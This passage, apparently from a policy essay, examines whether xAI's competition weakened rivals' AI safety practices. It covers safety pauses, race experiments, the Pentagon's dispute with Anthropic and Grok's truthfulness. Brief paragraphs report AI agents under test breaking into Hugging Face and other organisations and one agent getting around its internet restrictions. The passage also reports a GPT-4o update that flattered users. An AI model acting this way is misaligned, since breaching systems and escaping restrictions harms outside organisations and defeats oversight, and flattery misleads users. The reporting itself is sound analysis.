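Late or missing system cards that spring follow the same order. OpenAI released its Deep Research tool at the start of February 2025 and published the card more than three weeks later. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March and did not publish a card until mid-April. OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 that month with no card at all, saying the model was not at the frontier.

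Grok 4 cannot have caused any of this, because it appeared in July. Grok 3 is harder to rule out. xAI released it in February 2025, also without a model card, and Google's delay came five weeks later. But at most, Grok 3 added to a habit that the larger companies already had, since Deep Research came out before it and the tests of GPT-4o took place nine months before it. The companies were also under pressure from other rivals. DeepSeek had just released R1, and Google and OpenAI were mainly watching each other.

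### What rivals did after Grok 4

After xAI released Grok 4, Boaz Barak, a Harvard professor then working at OpenAI, publicly called the company's handling of safety "completely irresponsible". Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the lack of a system card "reckless", while admitting that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had problems with their releases too. Both men worked for competitors and had an interest in making xAI look bad. However, their criticism would make it embarrassing for OpenAI or Anthropic to release a model without a system card.

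OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not follow xAI's example on the launches that mattered most. OpenAI published a system card with GPT-5 on the day of the launch, and Google and Anthropic did the same that November with Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Eight days after Grok 4, OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, the first product it treated as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, and applied the stricter safeguards its framework required. This was a natural moment for OpenAI to relax its rules if Grok 4 was going to make it do so, especially since it had not shown that the agent could help a novice make a weapon. OpenAI said it was acting as a precaution.

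xAI's rivals had long published the kind of documents that it released in August 2025, so in this case xAI moved towards their practice. Public criticism may have helped, but governments were also applying pressure. xAI had promised a framework at an international summit in Seoul in 2024, and in July 2025 it agreed to the safety chapter of a European code of practice, while Meta refused to sign any of the code. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a framework, and a report with each new frontier model, which limits how far competition can push them to publish less. OpenAI has since explained how it meets the Californian and European rules, and says that its Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

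The pauses of 2026 are stronger evidence because they delayed the companies' work. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic found that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it said it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

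xAI launched Grok 4.6 on 12 August, in the middle of all this. It launched Grok 4.7 on 21 September, a day after another OpenAI agent had got around its internet restrictions. Within days OpenAI announced a wider pause in training and testing its most capable models, which the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI was now close to the position that Anthropic's policy describes, since it was holding back while a less careful competitor carried on. It could have cited that competitor as a reason not to pause. Instead it went ahead, and Axios reported in August that it planned to rewrite its safety rules because of the attack on Hugging Face.

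Anthropic went further in the autumn. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. In February, Anthropic had also set a goal of finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons safeguards at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that it met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early. Anthropic judged its own success, but a company cutting safety work to keep up with Grok would probably not have met the goal early.

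OpenAI and Anthropic may still have felt pressure from xAI. Grok was about half a year behind the best models by the summer of 2026, so the two companies could pause for several weeks without much fear that xAI would overtake them. A company might also pause after an embarrassing accident, whatever it thought of its competitors. The pauses show that any pressure from xAI was too weak to prevent them, but not how the two companies would have behaved if Grok had been only two weeks behind.

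### An experiment on who cuts safety first

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied this kind of pressure with people playing for money. They recruited participants online and paired them as rival companies. In every round, each player chose Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also paid more immediately. Players earned 1 unit each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.

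The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize. But the winner might then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

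With the 90% maximum, two players who always chose Unsafe could expect about 7 units each, compared with 59 each if both always chose Safe. Yet players in that group chose Unsafe 56% of the time, the same rate as with a 60% maximum. With a 10% maximum, the rate was 64%. Overall, the 338 people in the main analysis, in 172 pairs, chose Unsafe 58.4% of the time.

The predictions Fernández Domingos and Han registered in advance failed. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% did not make players more careful, and people who took more risks in a separate gambling task were no more likely to play Unsafe. The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the ones they found are less certain because they were not predicted in advance.

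The clearest pattern was that players imitated their opponents. For a player at an average position in the race who had just played Safe, the odds of playing Unsafe next were roughly 80% to 90% higher if the opponent had just played Unsafe rather than Safe. The link was statistically significant in every version of the main analysis that tested it. In the preregistered analysis it was weaker, with odds about a third higher, and just missed significance (p = 0.057).

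The evidence is weaker for the effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title. When both players had just chosen Safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. But this result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest models, and only barely (p = 0.048, versus 0.113 in the other). For players who had just chosen Unsafe, the effect disappeared or reversed. In a simpler model, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe, possibly because choosing Unsafe puts a player ahead.

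If AI companies follow the same pattern, the trailing company would probably cut safety first, and the leaders would copy it when they noticed. xAI would then be the likely one to start, which agrees with the version of Armstrong and colleagues' model in which weaker teams take the risks. But OpenAI was shortening its tests in May 2024, when it was far ahead of xAI. Either leaders cut safety too, or OpenAI was worried about losing its lead to another company.

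Imitation also depends on seeing what the other side does. The players saw every choice their opponent made. Rival developers can see that Grok 4 has no system card, but not how many days xAI spent testing it, so any copying should have shown up first in what they published. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic published system cards with their next flagship models, which is evidence against copying.

Every race in the experiment had two competitors, so the results can't show what happens when another joins. The players also risked only their own winnings, whereas a dangerous AI model could harm people who had no part in the decision. That might make a conscientious company more careful than the players were, or a selfish one less careful.

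### Whether rivals loosened their content rules to match Grok

xAI has sold Grok as a chatbot that will answer questions others refuse, and rivals have loosened their rules on ordinary content since it appeared. Here, for once, a rival named Grok. When Meta launched its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it said that they showed a strong political lean about as rarely as Grok did, and half as often as Meta's previous model. It also said that they refused fewer than 2% of questions on disputed political and social topics, down from 7%. Meta had evidently compared its model with Grok and thought the comparison worth advertising. But Republican politicians, newly in power, were accusing AI companies of left-wing bias at the time, so Grok may have been a convenient yardstick more than a cause.

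OpenAI's changes are harder to connect with xAI. In March 2025 OpenAI began letting its image generator make pictures of public figures, which Grok had done since August 2024. OpenAI said it wanted to prevent real harm without refusing whole subjects, and did not mention Grok.

In July 2025 xAI introduced a flirtatious animated companion. The next month Altman said he was proud that OpenAI had not put a "sexbot avatar" into ChatGPT, although doing so would have helped growth. In October he promised erotica for verified adults that December, but OpenAI missed that date. OpenAI had said in May 2024, before Grok could generate images, that it was considering allowing such material, though xAI's example may have made the idea less shocking.

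Rivals also saw the consequences of Grok's loose rules. Around New Year 2026, users got it to produce sexualised pictures of real women and of children, and Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked it. A company that does allow more jokes, politics or erotica has not necessarily weakened its protections against biological weapons. OpenAI, for example, introduced its strictest biology safeguards only months after relaxing its rules on images.

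### Why money and staff numbers do not settle it

The most direct test would compare each rival's safety spending before and after xAI became a serious competitor, but nobody has published the figures needed. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, calculates that one frontier developer spent at least 73% of its 2026 computing budget on something other than serving paying customers. That share combines training, research and internal use, so it does not show how much went to safety. The 5% for safety research in Gan's own model is an assumption.

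Even a company with full access to its own accounts would struggle to calculate exactly how much it spends on safety. Gan notes that safety research is hard to tell apart from research that makes models more capable, and that genuine safety work can also improve capabilities. For example, teaching a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and a better product.

Safety's share of spending can also fall while the amount spent on it rises. Anthropic's spending on computing nearly quadrupled between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. If safety's share of that spending had fallen from a hypothetical 5% to 3%, the company would still have spent more than twice as much on it. This could reasonably be called either a cut or an expansion.

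On 5 July 2023, a week before Musk announced xAI, OpenAI promised that over the next four years it would devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team responsible had never received close to that share, and OpenAI disbanded the team the same month. The team's co-leader, Jan Leike, resigned and complained that safety had come second to "shiny products". xAI was still well behind OpenAI at the time.

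Staff numbers have similar problems. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in August 2024 that the group working on the long-term safety of AGI had shrunk from about 30 people to 16. But Leike and some of the others who left went to Anthropic to do the same kind of work, so the number of safety researchers at one company can halve without the industry doing much less safety research. The numbers also don't show whether those who remained had enough time to test a model before its launch.

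## How another developer changes bargaining over safety terms

Some safety measures need the consent of customers or competitors. A developer may ask its customers to accept limits on how they use a model, or ask its competitors to slow down along with it. A new developer can make both requests easier to refuse. A customer that dislikes the limits can buy from the newcomer, and an agreement to slow down has to include one more company.

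### What a customer can turn to

An outside option is what a customer can turn to if a supplier refuses its terms. Suppose a customer values a model at $100 million a year if it can use the model freely, and $80 million if it has to respect the developer's limits (the numbers are invented and leave out the price). If the customer's only alternative is to do without AI, it will accept the limits. It will still accept them if a competitor offers a weaker model worth $60 million with no limits. But if another competitor offers a model worth $85 million with no limits, the customer will refuse the first developer's limits, and that developer must drop them or lose the contract.

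The $60 million model stops the developer from demanding limits that would cost the customer more than $40 million, but it has no further effect once the $85 million model is on sale. xAI's effect on a negotiation therefore depends on how well Grok could do the customer's work and on which other developers would have accepted the same terms.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, tested this in early 2026. Anthropic's Claude was then the only frontier model on the military's classified networks. Metz (2026) explains in *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* that Anthropic got there first by combining Claude with software from Palantir, a data analytics company already approved for classified work. OpenAI, Google and xAI belonged to the same $200 million pilot programme as Anthropic,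 but the military used their models only for unclassified work.

The Pentagon wanted a contract that let it use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic would not allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person involved. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) argued that the law did too little to limit surveillance. The government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He objected to the weapons because current models were too unreliable, but he did not rule them out for the future. The Pentagon answered that private companies should not try to control how the military operated.

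xAI accepted the Pentagon's standard. Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) reported on 23 February that the company had agreed to "all lawful use" of Grok on classified systems. The contract is not public, so xAI may have obtained conditions that outsiders don't know about.

The next day the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Amodei until 5:01 p.m. that Friday to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk, which keeps a company's products out of contractors' work for the Pentagon. Officials normally apply that label to firms linked to China. Amodei said the Pentagon also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply national defence needs. The Pentagon offered new wording, but Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands*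 (2026) reports that Anthropic said the wording made "virtually no progress" on either limit. Anthropic let the deadline pass, and Hegseth announced the designation within minutes.

Hours later, OpenAI announced its own agreement. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes the contract, which allows "all lawful purposes" but adds conditions. The models run only in the cloud, so the Pentagon cannot install them on a drone, and OpenAI keeps its own safeguards in place and security-cleared staff involved. The written limit on autonomous weapons is weaker because it applies only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy already requires human control. OpenAI says the contract refers to those rules as they stood when it signed, so a later change in policy would not loosen the limit.

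On 2 March the two sides added a ban on deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with data bought from companies, the practice Amodei had singled out. Metz reports doubts about how much the ban achieves. The Pentagon could still analyse data about Americans that it had collected unintentionally while monitoring foreigners. OpenAI might not notice a violation, and if it did, it could only cancel the service and sue for damages.

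Even so, OpenAI won the work without giving up all its conditions. Observers told Metz that the Pentagon had conceded to OpenAI what it refused Anthropic, and they took this as a sign that the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic was political. The Pentagon may also have been more willing to compromise because it had just broken with the only supplier on its classified networks. OpenAI says it asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every developer.

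On 1 May 2026 the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* named eight suppliers for classified networks: SpaceX (by then xAI's owner), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The department's stated aim was to avoid depending on a single vendor. In a letter to Hegseth that July, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) quoted a New York Times report that officials also hoped the new deals would push Anthropic to drop its reservations. They were evidently trying to use the alternative suppliers as leverage, though the report concerned the suppliers as a group, not xAI in particular.

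Anthropic sued in two courts, with different results. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the supply chain designation in March and struck it down on 27 August. Anthropic won four of its five claims, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026), and the judge found that officials had retaliated against it for criticising them in public. In Washington, Anthropic challenged a designation that the Pentagon had made under a different rule. Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that an appeals court ruled for the Pentagon by two to one on 25 September. The majority thought officials could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to block work that the contract allowed. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems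 and can forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

Neither court questioned the Pentagon's right to change suppliers. Even Lin wrote that it was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", as MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports. The law may protect a developer from punishment for its safety conditions, but not from losing the contract to a competitor with fewer conditions.

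### Whether Grok made the difference

The timing suggests that xAI weakened Anthropic's position. By the day before Hegseth's ultimatum, the Pentagon had a signed agreement with xAI, which was willing to work on classified systems without Anthropic's limits. Until then, dropping Claude would have left the Pentagon with no frontier model on those systems.

But Grok was a poor substitute. Engadget's *The US military will reportedly use Elon Musk's Grok AI* reports that officials did not consider it as advanced or reliable as Claude, and admitted that replacing Claude would be a challenge. The Pentagon gave itself up to six months to stop using Claude. In late March it was still relying on Claude for the bombing campaign in Iran, according to a Washington Post report cited in The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. The threat to use the Defense Production Act also suggests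 that Grok was inadequate, since officials with a good replacement would have had little reason to compel Anthropic.

The Pentagon also had better alternatives within reach. Axios reports that the Pentagon had already sped up talks with OpenAI and Google before Hegseth met Amodei, and expected both to sign. Sources described OpenAI as "not close" to a deal on 23 February, but it reached one four days later. If Musk had never founded xAI, the Pentagon would probably still have signed OpenAI by the night of the deadline and Google by 1 May.

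xAI could have affected the terms that OpenAI accepted. Altman began his own talks with the Pentagon on 25 February, two days after the news of xAI's agreement, so he could no longer argue that no serious developer would accept "all lawful use". OpenAI said that it shared both of Anthropic's limits. Without xAI, the two companies and Google might have held out together for firmer wording. Warren asked Hegseth how xAI's February contract differed from the later ones, and whether all eight companies had the same terms. His answers would help to settle this, as would the drafts that OpenAI and the Pentagon exchanged that week.

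Anthropic never gave up its limits, but it lost the chance to apply them to the military's use of AI, and any willing competitor could have caused that loss. It kept some bargaining power by building better models. Lin noted in August that the government was still discussing the use of Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, for sensitive work. xAI can weaken this bargaining power only when Grok comes close to matching the model the customer wants.

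### The call to slow down

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", calling for slower development so that safety research and institutions could catch up. The news agency ANI reported that he proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination among developers on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to admitting the evaluators without waiting for other developers. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and Musk posted "Dario is right".

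Musk's post did not commit xAI to anything specific. The position also suited a company about half a year behind the best models, because xAI could catch up if the leaders paused. xAI launched Grok 4.7 nine days after the essay. This is weak evidence that he was insincere, because Amodei wanted the industry to slow down together and xAI must have nearly finished the model by then.

xAI took a more concrete step on 29 September, when it signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence along with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Nvidia. As Gan describes it, each company is to monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models, have an internal team check those controls, engage an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and give an independent board committee oversight of the results. The companies will also meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord is voluntary and carries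 no penalties. It leaves each company free to develop as fast as it likes, and nobody has to publish an audit.

### What one developer can achieve alone

In one case in Gan's model of the race, a single developer out of three slows down. It cuts the share of its computing used for research from 50% to 0.06%, the share that would earn the three developers the most if they all had to choose the same one. The other two reduce theirs only to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, whereas a rule holding all three to 0.06% would lower it to 6%. One developer's restraint therefore achieves 27% of the reduction that the rule would.

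Most of that reduction comes from the restrained developer's own slowdown. If the other two did not react, Gan's formulas would still give a probability of about 61%, a fifth of the reduction under the common rule. A fourth developer weakens the effect because each developer then accounts for a smaller share of the danger. If one of four developers slowed to 0.06% and the others stayed at the model's upper limit, the probability would fall from 81% to about 72%, an eighth of the common rule's reduction.

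An extra developer can also change how the others respond when one slows down a little. Each competitor then becomes more likely to win the prize for commercial leadership, which gives it more to lose in a catastrophe but can also make a further head start worth more. Gan finds that the competitors slow down too if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times the value of a developer's other business, where N is the number of developers, and speed up if it is less. The threshold is 3 with three developers and 8 with four. Gan assumes the prize is exactly 3 times that value, so with three developers a small slowdown by one has no effect on the others. With four, it would tempt the others to speed up if they weren't already going as fast as they could.

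The accord does not slow the race in this model, because each developer gains as much as before from arriving early. It could still make catastrophe less likely if the audits led developers to do more safety research. If every developer raised safety from 5% to 25% of its computing, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 53.6%, even though each would also raise its research share from 50% to 75%. With safety at 25% and a common rule on speed, the probability would be 4.1%.

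Gan does not model how audits work in practice. A board committee could delay a training run because of an alarming audit report, so the accord could still slow that company. But a company that ignored the report would face no penalty.

### When two firms can slow down together

Developers in Gan's model each pick one pace and keep it, so none of them can react if another speeds up. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can watch each other and change speed at any time. Under some conditions, the firms can then restrain themselves without a law.

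Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), while safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. Only when the more capable firm is ahead of safety knowledge can a disaster happen, at any time, and end both firms' profits. A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability rises and shrink at rate β as its rival's capability rises.

The result depends on the effective hazard, which expresses the risk of racing as a single constant rate of disaster.

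- Below (1 − g)(α − β), two level firms cannot sustain a safe pace, because either would do better by racing.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria, so each firm's best choice depends on what it expects from the other.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not, because a leader would gain by slowing for a while even if its rival always raced.

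With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. If the effective hazard is 0.9 and the firms discount future profits at a rate of 3, two evenly matched firms that keep to the speed of safety knowledge each earn 0.40 in the model's units, compared with 0.34 if both race. But neither firm can get the better result alone. In one example, a firm that starts slightly ahead slows until its rival catches up and then has to race anyway. It earns 1.5% less than if it had raced throughout.

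In the middle range, an agreement can hold because each firm knows that if it cheats, the other will start racing. This works only if firms detect cheating quickly. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that can hide a new capability until they deploy it, after a fixed delay. A firm can then race in secret and build a lead that its rival never closes. If the hazard is a constant 0.9 whenever the leader is ahead of safety knowledge, cheating is worthwhile under their formula once the delay exceeds about 0.61 units of time. At a hazard of 0.6 the limit is about 0.09, so firms that worry less about disaster need to see each other's work much sooner.

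The evaluators Amodei proposed placing inside each company could shorten the delay if they told competitors what they saw, but the accord's auditors don't have to do this. Anthropic's decision in November to pause general releases of new advanced models could make the problem worse, because if Anthropic keeps training models it doesn't release, competitors will find it harder to tell how far ahead it is.

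The boundaries in this model apply to two firms and can't simply be extended to six. Companies would surely still need to catch cheating early, but this is harder when each has five others to watch. The threat to race is also less targeted in a larger group, because racing punishes the companies that kept their word along with the one that broke it.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, only the most capable firm creates danger, and in their pacing equilibrium the firm behind keeps racing until it catches up. By that reasoning, xAI could have raced at full speed for some time in autumn 2026 without wrecking an agreement among the leaders, provided those companies were willing to lose their lead and xAI then slowed down too. In Gan's model, every developer's research adds to the danger, so a trailing company that kept racing would undermine the agreement from the start.

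### Signatures and laws

There is a good case for including xAI in any agreement. A signatory of the accord has promised to accept an outside auditor and meet its competitors regularly, and those competitors can't point to it as a reckless holdout to excuse their own shortcuts. But these are reasons to prefer that xAI sign rather than refuse. Whether Musk's entry made restraint harder depends on a comparison with an industry without xAI, where an agreement would have needed one fewer signature. xAI's signature also doesn't show that it would join an agreement to slow down, because the accord did not require it to slow down at all.

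A binding law largely removes the difficulty of getting more developers to agree, since a legislature does not need each one's consent. In Gan's model, developers under a common rule can accept a month's delay on the same terms whether there are three or six of them. The accord allows its steps to be made law later. Gan points out that this would make the controls and audits compulsory but still let each company choose its own speed.

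A developer that secretly broke a law limiting the speed of AI development would gain on the others, so inspectors would have to watch all of them. An American law also would not bind developers in China. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect the leading companies. A rule that slowed every company equally would preserve the leaders' advantage over xAI, while one that held back only the most capable models could let xAI catch up. Musk could therefore sincerely support pacing and still oppose an equal slowdown.

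## Musk's argument that a truth-seeking rival is needed

A newcomer that speeds up the race could still be worth having if it makes the outcome safer. Musk made this argument for xAI before the company had a product, and OpenAI's lawyers questioned him under oath about parts of it in 2026.

### How Musk has made the case

Musk made most of this argument in an April 2023 interview with Fox News host Tucker Carlson. TechCentral reported that he accused OpenAI of "training the AI to lie". Fortune's *Elon Musk says he will launch a ChatGPT rival called 'TruthGPT'* (2023) reported that he also worried OpenAI was teaching ChatGPT to be politically correct. He proposed instead an AI that would try to understand the universe. *Elon Musk says he will start 'TruthGPT' AI* quotes him as saying that such an AI "is unlikely to annihilate humans because we are an interesting part of the universe".

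In the same interview, Musk called Microsoft with OpenAI, and Google with DeepMind, the field's two "heavyweights". Carlson suggested that the world needed a third option, and Musk agreed, according to the newsletter Botified.

On the day he announced xAI that July, Musk said he would pause work on very advanced AI if he could, but that this did not seem realistic, so he would "grow an AI in a good way" (NBC San Diego's *Musk Discusses His New Company XAI, 'Superintelligence,' and China* has the fullest account). He had already admitted that he never expected anyone to agree to the pause he had called for (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk 'didn't think anyone would actually agree' to A.I. pause*).

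Two days after the announcement, Musk and his new staff discussed their plans in public. One of the staff, Kyle Kosic, said that "the biggest danger of AI is monopolization by a couple of entities" (McBride and Metz, 2023, *Elon Musk asks why there's no 'massive evidence of aliens'*).

Musk has continued to make this argument. On a podcast with the Indian investor Nikhil Kamath in November 2025, he said that forcing an AI to believe false things could drive it insane. When xAI released Grok 4.5 in July 2026, he called it "maximally truth-seeking" compared with its competitors, Axios reported.

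Musk's testimony in the lawsuit against OpenAI complicated his argument for a rival. He said that the way to make AI safe was to free its builders from having to earn financial returns, then acknowledged that xAI is for-profit, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). When OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, asked whether for-profit status was a safety risk, Musk said it "creates some safety risk" and agreed that xAI has that risk too, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026).

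Savitt also asked Musk why he had not started another non-profit. Musk replied, "I thought I had started a nonprofit with OpenAI but they stole it" (Ortutay, 2026, *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand*). The jury rejected his claims in May because he had sued too late, so its verdict is not evidence of whose approach to AI is safer.

Put together, his statements make four claims:

- Somebody will build very advanced AI whether or not Musk takes part.
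- The leading developers teach their models to say things that are false or politically convenient.
- An AI devoted to truth would be safer for people.
- A strong rival stops one or two companies from controlling the technology.

Savitt suggested that Musk mainly wanted control and profit. That may be right, but people can make good arguments for selfish reasons, so Musk's motives do not show whether his claims are true.

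### Why "it will happen anyway" is not enough

Musk was probably right that AI development would go on without him, since none of the leading developers had agreed to pause. But even if a newcomer cannot affect whether people build very advanced AI, it can affect how soon and how carefully they do.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that such an AI is certain to arrive and has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. If a newcomer makes the whole industry build it a month sooner, and the lost month of safety research adds 0.01 to the cumulative hazard, Gan's measure of danger, the chance of catastrophe rises to 20.8%. If the newcomer has a 10% chance of building it first, it offsets that increase only if its own AI would have less than a 12.8% chance of causing a catastrophe. The newcomer must therefore be much safer than its competitors or induce them to become safer.

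There is little evidence that xAI made its rivals release models sooner, so the true loss may be much smaller than a month. Less extra safety would be needed to justify a smaller loss. But Musk could not have known in 2023 how rivals would react, and he planned to compete with the leaders at a scale they would notice.

Saying "it will happen anyway" also means assuming that everyone else's pace is fixed. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects to this reasoning as applied to competing countries, arguing that if one side decides to race, its opponents become more likely to race too. The same could be true of companies, whose managers and investors watch their competitors.

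Wanting a pause can be consistent with founding an AI company. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms race partly because others do. UChicago Harris quotes Bueno de Mesquita as saying that firms may support regulation because common rules relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. But each added firm makes the race in the model riskier, so Musk's decision to found xAI could have been reasonable for him and still harmed everyone else.

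### What earlier founders said

Altman had made this argument to Musk in a May 2015 email, writing that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI and that it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. They co-founded OpenAI that December. The email later became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

Musk told a similar story in court, where he said Google co-founder Larry Page had called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans than AI. According to Aaj TV's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*, Musk asked himself what the opposite of Google would be and settled on "an open-source nonprofit".

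Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic the next year. Anthropic's version of the argument is that if powerful AI is coming regardless, developers focused on safety should be at the frontier. It also says it needs frontier models to do useful safety research, a more specific reason than distrust of the existing companies.

Anthropic at first tried to avoid speeding up the race. It had trained an early version of Claude by spring 2022 but used it for safety research instead of releasing it. Press accounts have suggested that OpenAI hurried ChatGPT out that November because it feared Anthropic. If so, holding Claude back did not keep the race from speeding up.

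Musk made the argument again in 2023, this time counting OpenAI among the companies that needed a rival. A year later another OpenAI co-founder, Ilya Sutskever, left and started Safe Superintelligence, which planned to build nothing else until it had a safe superintelligent AI.

Anyone who distrusts the leading developers can use the same argument, and each new company gives the next founder another developer to distrust, so the argument sets no limit on the number of competitors. Its repetition does not prove that any of these founders was insincere or wrong.

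Well-meaning people who decide separately can also start more companies than a sensible group would choose to. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) mentions the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious actor determines the outcome. Suppose another AI company would do more harm than good, and each of six potential founders has a 20% chance of mistakenly thinking otherwise. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.8⁶, or about 74%. A founder's sincere belief that a company was needed is therefore weak evidence that it was.

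Founders have also tended to weaken their promises once they needed money. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports Altman's testimony that a for-profit structure was the only way for OpenAI to raise enough money. xAI gave up its public-benefit status, and Anthropic weakened its safety promises.

But a new company can improve the industry's habits if it does something better than its competitors and they copy it. For example, Anthropic published the first safety framework of its kind in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published theirs within the next eight months. xAI was supposed to set this kind of example in truthfulness.

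### Whether rivals teach their models to lie

Musk's accusation has some support from two cases in which a developer trained a model for something other than accuracy. In February 2024 Google's Gemini produced pictures of racially diverse German soldiers from the Nazi era, because Google had tuned it to show a range of people without making exceptions for historical scenes. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered users. The company had given too much weight in training to answers people liked.

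But neither company seems to have wanted the falsehoods, and both corrected them after complaints. A model's refusal to discuss a subject is different, since it may be annoying without being dishonest.

Many models do seem to lean left. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025), in *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, asked about 10,000 Americans to judge 24 models' answers to political questions. They rated OpenAI's models as the most left-leaning and xAI's as the second most. The study measured perceived slant, not accuracy. Still, if even Musk's company produced models with this slant, much of it probably comes from the text and human ratings used in training rather than from a deliberate policy.

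Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026) reports Musk's admission that xAI had partly distilled OpenAI's models, which also fits poorly with the accusation. If OpenAI had taught its models to lie, xAI was training partly on the outputs of dishonest models. Careful filtering might remove the worst examples, but OpenAI's models would be an odd source for a company founded to escape their influence.

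### How truthful Grok is

Independent tests do not show a consistent advantage for Grok. Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked them to identify each article and its source. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked chatbots about ten false claims in the news, wording each question three ways.

The research firm Artificial Analysis asked models 6,000 factual questions in its AA-Omniscience test. It added points for right answers and deducted them for wrong ones, so a model scored higher by admitting it didn't know than by answering wrongly. Anthropic tested political balance by giving models matching requests from opposing sides, such as requests for essays for and against the same policy, and checking whether the models treated them equally.

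| Test | What it measured | Grok | Rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tow Center, March 2025 | Wrong answers about news sources (lower is better) | Grok 3: 94% | ChatGPT: 67%; Perplexity: 37% |
| NewsGuard, August 2025 | Answers repeating a false claim (lower is better) | Grok: 33% | ChatGPT: 40%; Gemini: 17%; Claude: 10% |
| Artificial Analysis, November 2025 | Right answers minus wrong ones, from −100 to 100 (higher is better) | Grok 4: 1 | Claude Opus 4.1: 5; GPT-5.1: 2 |
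| Anthropic, November 2025 | Even-handed treatment of political requests (higher is better) | Grok 4: 96% | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 97%; Claude Opus 4.1: 95%; GPT-5: 89% |

Grok 3's score in the Tow Center test was very poor, but xAI was still testing its search tool, and finding the right web page is a narrow skill. NewsGuard used only 30 questions per chatbot, so Grok's lead over ChatGPT was just two answers. Anthropic was evaluating its own competitors and used Claude as the grader, though Grok 4 still scored slightly higher than Claude. The political result supports Musk's claim that Grok is fairer than ChatGPT, but Gemini and Claude did about as well as Grok.

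The Artificial Analysis test is more informative because it measures accuracy separately from how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. Grok 4 answered about 40% of the questions correctly, the best result at the time. But of the questions it did not answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer to 64%, compared with 51% for GPT-5.1.

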